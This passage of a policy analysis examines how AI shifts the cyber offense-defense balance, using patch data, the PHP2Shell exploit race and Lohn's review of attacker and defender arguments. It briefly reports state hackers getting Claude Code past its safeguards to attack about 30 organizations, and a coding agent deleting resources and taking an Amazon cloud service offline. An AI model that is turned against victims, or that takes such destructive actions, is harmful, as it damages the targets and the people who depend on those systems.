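All the data in the model come from studies published between 2015 and 2018. The best recent measurements cover vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalog. Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, analyzed more than a billion patching records for these flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi 2026) reports that in 2025, 35 percent of affected installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in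 2024.

CSET's baseline curve would leave 82 percent unpatched after 28 days, and the fivefold speedup would leave 38 percent. For the flaws that matter most, defenders seem to have come close to the speedup that Lohn and Jackson imagined. The comparison somewhat overstates their speed, because CISA may list a flaw well after its patch appears, and organizations that pay for Qualys's tools probably patch faster than most. About 9 percent of installations also had no near-term prospect of a fix, which CSET's curve does not allow for.

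The slowdown in 2025 came from the growing number of affected installations, which rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. Subtracting the open backlog from the total shows that organizations closed about 343 million within 28 days in 2025, nine times as many as at the start of the period, but the backlog still grew from 31 million to 184 million. Verizon, a telecommunications company that uses these data in its annual breach report, suggests that this may be close to a "speed of light" for patching that depends on human review and approval. Abbasi concludes that organizations need automated patching, which is also in Qualys's commercial interest.

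Verizon's own figures are worse because Verizon counts a vulnerability as fixed only once an organization has fully patched it. The trade publication CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, which Verizon blames on the growing number of vulnerabilities.

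The number of vulnerabilities to patch rose again in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found 45 percent more published vulnerabilities in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, though Flashpoint, which counts differently, found an increase of only 8 percent. A new CISA directive recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Even the organizations in Qualys's data would have to patch much faster to meet that target.

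### How soon attackers strike

Google's threat analysts measure the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attackers, on average, used the flaw before a patch existed. The change is large, but the average covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can lower it substantially. AI also does not explain most of the change. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that Google's security firm Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

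VulnCheck's data look steadier. The share of exploited vulnerabilities that were exploited within about a month of publication barely moved, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in the first half of 2026 (calculated from VulnCheck's counts). The median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, largely because vulnerabilities published more than two years earlier dropped from 26 to 19 percent of the total.

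The timing within that first month did change. The share exploited by publication day fell from 29 to 23 percent, close to the 2024 level reported in *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026). The share first exploited over the following 31 days rose from 9 to 15 percent. Faster patch adoption can help most in those weeks, because a fix usually exists by then. Half a year of data is too little to establish a trend, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

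### PHP2Shell

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker 2026) describes one such race involving PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of some 70 percent of websites. Researchers had found worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits. The PHP Foundation then spent months quietly getting patches to the largest web hosts before publishing them on October 21.

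Amazon detected the first attempts to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the bugs themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day.

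Few of these attempts seem to have worked at first. By October 26, one group's decoy servers and sensors had logged more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins on another researcher's decoys, which were deliberately configured to be easy targets, but no known mass exploitation. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. The situation may have worsened afterwards. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, dated November 4, reported in the headline that a new chained exploit was ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the industry had overreacted.

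The closest match in the 2022 model is the case with instant exploits and instant patches, in which 97 percent of machines would still be exposed after five days. Two factors missing from the model help explain why the actual outcome was milder. Big hosts had patches before the public did, so patching began on many servers before the five-day period began. The model also treats an exploit as either existing or not, but a PHP2Shell exploit that worked on one server could fail on another. Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

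Millions of servers and websites were still unpatched at the end of October. Some run PHP versions that have no patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for PHP 8.2 through 8.5 but none for 8.1 or older, so anyone running those older versions has to upgrade, which can mean rewriting parts of a website.

### Where the delay is now

Adoption is still the slowest stage for most vulnerabilities that have a patch. It has sped up for known-exploited flaws, but it takes weeks, while a capable team can write an exploit in a day, as one did for PHP2Shell.

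The model was not built to capture how patch development has changed. Open-source projects have fallen far behind in patching the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports to them, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* describes "a growing patch gap" among flaws that AI has found. Most of this delay comes before disclosure, and so before the period the model covers, and it does no harm as long as nobody else finds the same flaw. As AI models that can find such flaws become more widely available, others are more likely to find the same ones, and instant patch writing would be worth more compared with the 2022 estimate.

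## The 2025 review of arguments about data, adoption and attacker limits

The 2022 models quantified three narrow parts of cybersecurity. In April 2025, Lohn took a broader approach in the same paper that examined how people measure the balance. He searched the literature for reasons to think that attackers or defenders have the advantage, and considered how AI might change each one. A month later, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) summarized the results for policymakers and added nine recommendations.

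### Eighteen arguments and four levels of AI

Lohn found nine published arguments for each side. He added 48 claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive, which Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis had collected for a forthcoming paper. He did not judge whether any of these was true. For the old saying that attackers need only one success, he asked only whether AI would make it matter more or less.

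Lohn considered four levels of AI. At the *status quo* level, AI speeds up skilled people but needs step-by-step guidance and makes too many errors to work alone. *Reliable and independent* AI can do common, well-documented tasks without supervision. *Expert* AI matches the best humans at rare and creative work, such as finding new vulnerabilities. At the level of *hard limits*, AI surpasses every human and is constrained only by mathematics and physics; for example, it could not copy data faster than the network connection allows. He noted that abilities need not advance together, so an AI could be an expert at finding flaws and still write unreliable code. AI in 2026 looks much like that mixture.

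The table condenses what he concluded about the eighteen arguments. (A systematic vulnerability is the same mistake repeated in many programs. A systemic one sits in a component that many others depend on.)

| Published argument | Favors | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defense | Small organizations could configure systems as well as large ones do |
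| Defense can be resilient | Defense | AI can identify unacceptable risks, but replacing manual controls makes recovery harder |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defense | AI can read far more logs, but attackers can deceive it |
| Defenders can provision local resources | Defense | Defenders can often run larger models than intruders can |
| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Defense | AI could add both layers and attackers |
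| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense | AI defenders can share discoveries widely |
| Attack takes time | Defense | Any speedup weakens this advantage |
| Offense risks escalation | Defense | Fewer errors could make attackers bolder; misjudging a rival could make AI attacks riskier |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defense | Little direct change |
| Attackers need only one success | Offense | More attempts mean that each one must fail more often |
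| Attackers choose whom to strike | Offense | More software means more targets, but hardening leaves fewer easy ones |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Offense | Attackers could react faster to openings, though defenders may gain more from speed |
| Attackers choose their goals | Offense | An agent could pick a goal once inside, without contacting its operators |
| Targets are easy to find | Offense | AI may help defenders find attackers |
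| Defense requires reliability | Offense | AI could test updates before owners install them |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Offense | Faster progress helps attackers where approvals set the pace |
| Defense has systematic vulnerabilities | Offense | AI could repeat one mistake widely, or vary its code on request |
| Defense has systemic vulnerabilities | Offense | AI could add dependencies, but also map them |

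Lohn drew 44 likely effects from these arguments but no overall winner. Counting the effects doesn't show which side AI favors, because he didn't weight the arguments and some effects could favor either side (one is "increase or decrease systematic vulnerabilities"). He used structured brainstorming and called the evaluations "preliminary and uncertain".

The brief does favor one side on some points. It identifies strategic advantages for attackers, who could prepare operations in time for a crisis and replace lost access sooner. It also predicts that AI will strengthen technical defenses, as long as vulnerabilities are not found faster than defenders can fix them. Open-source projects already fail to meet that condition. By November 2026, they had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

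### What defenders can see and share

Defenders can record far more about their own networks than an intruder can see, but they throw much of this data away because nobody could read it all. Small organizations also can't afford someone to watch the alerts at night. Lohn expected AI to help a lot by reading more of the logs, connecting events recorded in different places and, once it was reliable enough, investigating alerts on its own.

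But a patient attacker can learn a network too. Rob Joyce, who led the offensive cyber team at the US National Security Agency, said his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and secured it. New tactics are also hard to detect, because a detector learns from examples. There are always fewer examples of a new tactic than of an old one, and none of a tactic that nobody has noticed. Lohn thought that simulated battles between AI attackers and defenders might supply some of the missing data, but he wasn't sure how useful that data would be. Attackers can also deceive the detector, and he observed that there have historically been more ways to deceive more capable models.

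Collecting data also creates a target. A model trained on all of an agency's classified reports would be far easier to steal than the reports themselves, which are stored in separate places.

The case for defenders is stronger on sharing. One company's discovery can quickly become an antivirus update for everyone. Attackers contribute by accident, because intelligence agencies also hack criminals, and antivirus software on a criminal's computer may catch an agency's tools. Attackers who trade exploits with one another risk exposing them to defenders. Exposure matters less for hardware flaws, which may remain unfixed for years after everyone knows about them.

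The security consultancy NCC Group goes further in its *International AI Safety Report*. It argues that defenders have better training data, since they publish what they learn while the best attack tools stay secret. It also argues that defenders can use the most capable AI models openly, while attackers have to worry about being watched. States may be a partial exception. Lohn thought that classified data and tools could give a government a lead in offensive AI even if companies built the best general models.

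### What limits an attacker's AI

Lohn expected intruders to make do with small AI models or small amounts of data, because using more could expose them. For example, a hospital could easily run a model on a large server to search a gigabyte of its software for flaws. An intruder in the hospital's network who wanted to do the same search would have to run the model on the hospital's own machines, where the load might be noticed, or send the gigabyte to a model elsewhere, which might create noticeable traffic. Lohn did not conclude that defending would be easier, because attackers and defenders do such different jobs that a small model may be good enough for some of the attacker's tasks.

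He also thought that people overrate speed. Copying files and encrypting disks already happen about as fast as the hardware allows, and attackers often go slowly to avoid notice. Automatic spread is not new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware, which moved between networks by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers.

AI can speed up slow intellectual work, such as writing exploits or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). How much this shortens an operation depends on how long the other steps take. If an operation takes ten weeks and finding a flaw takes two of them, an AI that finds flaws instantly saves only two weeks. Defenders can also add delays. Many systems already lock a user out after too many wrong passwords, and they could also require a person's approval before anyone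 encrypts a disk or moves very large files.

None of this restrains an attacker who works outside the victim's network. Anyone can search open-source code for vulnerabilities on their own computer, using any model, for as long as they can afford it, and Mythos Preview's results have since shown how productive such searches can be. Attackers can study stolen material just as freely. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, describes an Anthropic threat report about an espionage group linked to Russia's Midnight Blizzard. The group stole the development kit for a military drone's vision system, then spent several days reverse-engineering it out of reach of the drone maker's alarms and learned the details of an unannounced product.

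### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was an early public test of these limits. Hackers working for the Chinese state got Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to ignore its safeguards and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies. AI carried out up to 90 percent of the attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. The hackers broke into only a few of the targets.

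The attackers used a leading commercial model on its maker's platform, so they did not have to fit a small model onto a victim's computer, and Lohn's limit on local computing mattered less than one might expect. However, CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic caught the campaign only because its staff monitor the platform for abuse, and expects the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to be less visible. Lohn's review had distinguished between models used through a provider, which can refuse customers and keep logs, and capable models that are freely available to run on private hardware, where nobody can do that. The defenders' advantage in using the best models openly will therefore shrink as the freely available ones improve.

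The campaign also gives some idea of which attacks AI helps most. Joshua Wallin of CNAS told Breaking Defense (2025) that speed and automation seemed valuable even to a highly capable attacker, but that he couldn't imagine Claude being "super useful" for something like Stuxnet, the tailor-made attack on Iranian nuclear sites that also required physical access. Lohn saw more potential for AI in such attacks, because these sites often have no internet connection and an agent that makes its own decisions can keep working where its operators cannot reach it. It would still have to run on whatever computers it found inside.

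### Layered defenses against many attackers

According to the May 2025 brief, layered defenses "appear promising" against large numbers of intelligent attackers. Lohn had concluded in another paper, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), that a few more or slightly better defenses might protect against exponentially more independent attackers. For example, if each layer stops 90 percent of attempts, regardless of what happens at the other layers, one attempt in 1,000 gets past three layers and one in 10,000 gets past four. A single extra layer can therefore offset a tenfold increase in attackers.

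By December Lohn sounded more worried. He published an op-ed in *The National Interest* about what the espionage campaign meant for this strategy. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes the op-ed's warning as "the breakdown of core defenses like defense in depth against adaptive, large-scale attackers".

The word "adaptive" may explain much of the change. In the arithmetic above, an attacker who fails at any layer starts again from the beginning, and needs 1,000 attempts on average to pass three layers. An attacker who can keep its place, or repeat whatever worked on the earlier layers, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. A fourth layer then adds only ten attempts instead of 9,000. Layers are therefore much weaker against an attacker that learns than against many separate attackers. However, this arithmetic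 ignores the chance that the defender will notice a failed attempt and remove the attacker. Most of the 30 targets in the 2025 campaign seem to have withstood the attack, but that is weak evidence about later and more capable models.

Independence also matters for the claim that attackers need only one success. Lohn imagined a defending AI that has found and blocked a million methods of attack, facing a weaker AI that knows a thousand. If each draws its methods at random from the same pool, the attacker probably knows one that the defender missed. Even if the defender has blocked 99.9 percent of the pool, the chance that at least one of the thousand still works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, none of the attacker's methods will work. Real searches presumably fall in between, and researchers could measure how much two AI systems'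 discoveries overlap.

### Why defenders adopt AI more slowly

Attackers can use a new tool the day they get it. A government office has to buy it and get it approved, and classified networks require a further process. Staff may also need permission to act during an attack, for instance to wipe an infected laptop. Lohn concluded that where approvals determine how fast defenders can move, faster progress in AI benefits attackers more. Saxton notes that attackers took three hours to get from a stolen login token to full administrator control, while a new detection rule takes weeks to go live in government.

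Organizations have good reasons for some of these delays. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many other industries. Attackers lose less when their tools crash, although a failed attack can reveal their methods.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), built a general argument on this difference in September 2026. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon reasons that an exploit either works or doesn't, a clear signal of the kind automated systems handle well. Defenders often have no such signal. After a quiet week, they can't tell whether a new firewall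 rule worked or nobody attacked. They also act on the live systems they protect, so a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

In December 2025, an AI coding agent took part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours after it chose to delete and recreate what it was working on, according to a Financial Times story cited by Axios. The agent wasn't being used for cyber defense, but a defensive agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake.

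Chismon's argument is most convincing for changes to live systems. It is weaker for software that nobody uses yet, because developers can test an AI-written fix without taking anyone offline. Much of the hardening Lohn hoped for would happen at that stage. Chismon also supports some defensive uses of AI. He suggests starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing threat reports, and the NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. The NCSC also helped write the case for using AI in hardening and threat detection in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. Chismon was describing what defenders can safely hand over to AI now, while Lohn asked what they could do if it became reliable.

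The record up to September 2026 did not clearly support the claim that attackers would pull ahead. Martin notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may be slow adopters too, or many of their attacks may go unseen, as CNAS fears. Experts interviewed in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think familiar security practices can largely control the risk. Others think there is less time to prepare. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have models with similar cyber abilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already. In December the NCSC warned of a "major step change" in what AI can do for attackers.

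The gap between organizations may matter as much as the gap between attackers and defenders. Lohn thought widely available expert AI could let every organization protect itself as well as the best-defended companies do. Small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to protect. But BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the NCSC's parent agency GCHQ, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organizations that can adopt AI for defense and those that can't. Just Security, a law and policy publication, likewise argues that the benefit depends on wide adoption, which is harder for small organizations to afford. How much they benefit also depends on how they get the AI. A dental practice with no technical staff would benefit from AI built into software it already runs, but would gain little from an agent that someone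 has to buy, configure and supervise.

### What Lohn recommended

Lohn advised rewarding reliability over originality because defenders have to get many dull tasks right, such as adjusting settings and summarizing alerts, while attackers depend more on novelty and can tolerate errors. He wanted funders, benchmark designers and journalists to stop favoring impressive new feats over consistent work.

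Lohn also asked funders to invest in provable security, which means mathematically proving that a program cannot fail in specified ways. To break such a program, even a superhuman AI would have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, for example that the hardware works correctly. So far only a few small pieces of software and hardware have such proofs. Experts believe that most of today's encryption algorithms are hard to break but have not proved it, and Lohn warned that a sufficiently intelligent AI could break them.

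Live patching, which updates a program without restarting it, would remove one cause of slow patch adoption, but it would not make faulty updates safer. Lohn looked to AI to reduce that risk by testing updates before owners install them, and he expected faster testing to help more than faster patch writing. He also wanted the owners of critical systems to rehearse for many new vulnerabilities appearing at once, including the decision to switch a system off until a fix is ready.

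Lohn's remaining recommendations trade some convenience for safety. He wanted critical systems to keep manual controls, and operators to keep the skill to use them, because an attacker who takes over a digital controller can't take over a person in the same way. He also wanted designers to build in more delays and human approvals. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told Axios that he expects AI agents to fight each other within five years with few humans involved on either side. Every approval would then slow the defender too. Delays would do the least harm on actions that are dangerous and rarely urgent, such as encrypting a whole disk. It is harder to decide whether wiping an infected laptop should require approval, since waiting gives the intruder more time, but without approval a deceived agent could wipe the wrong machine.
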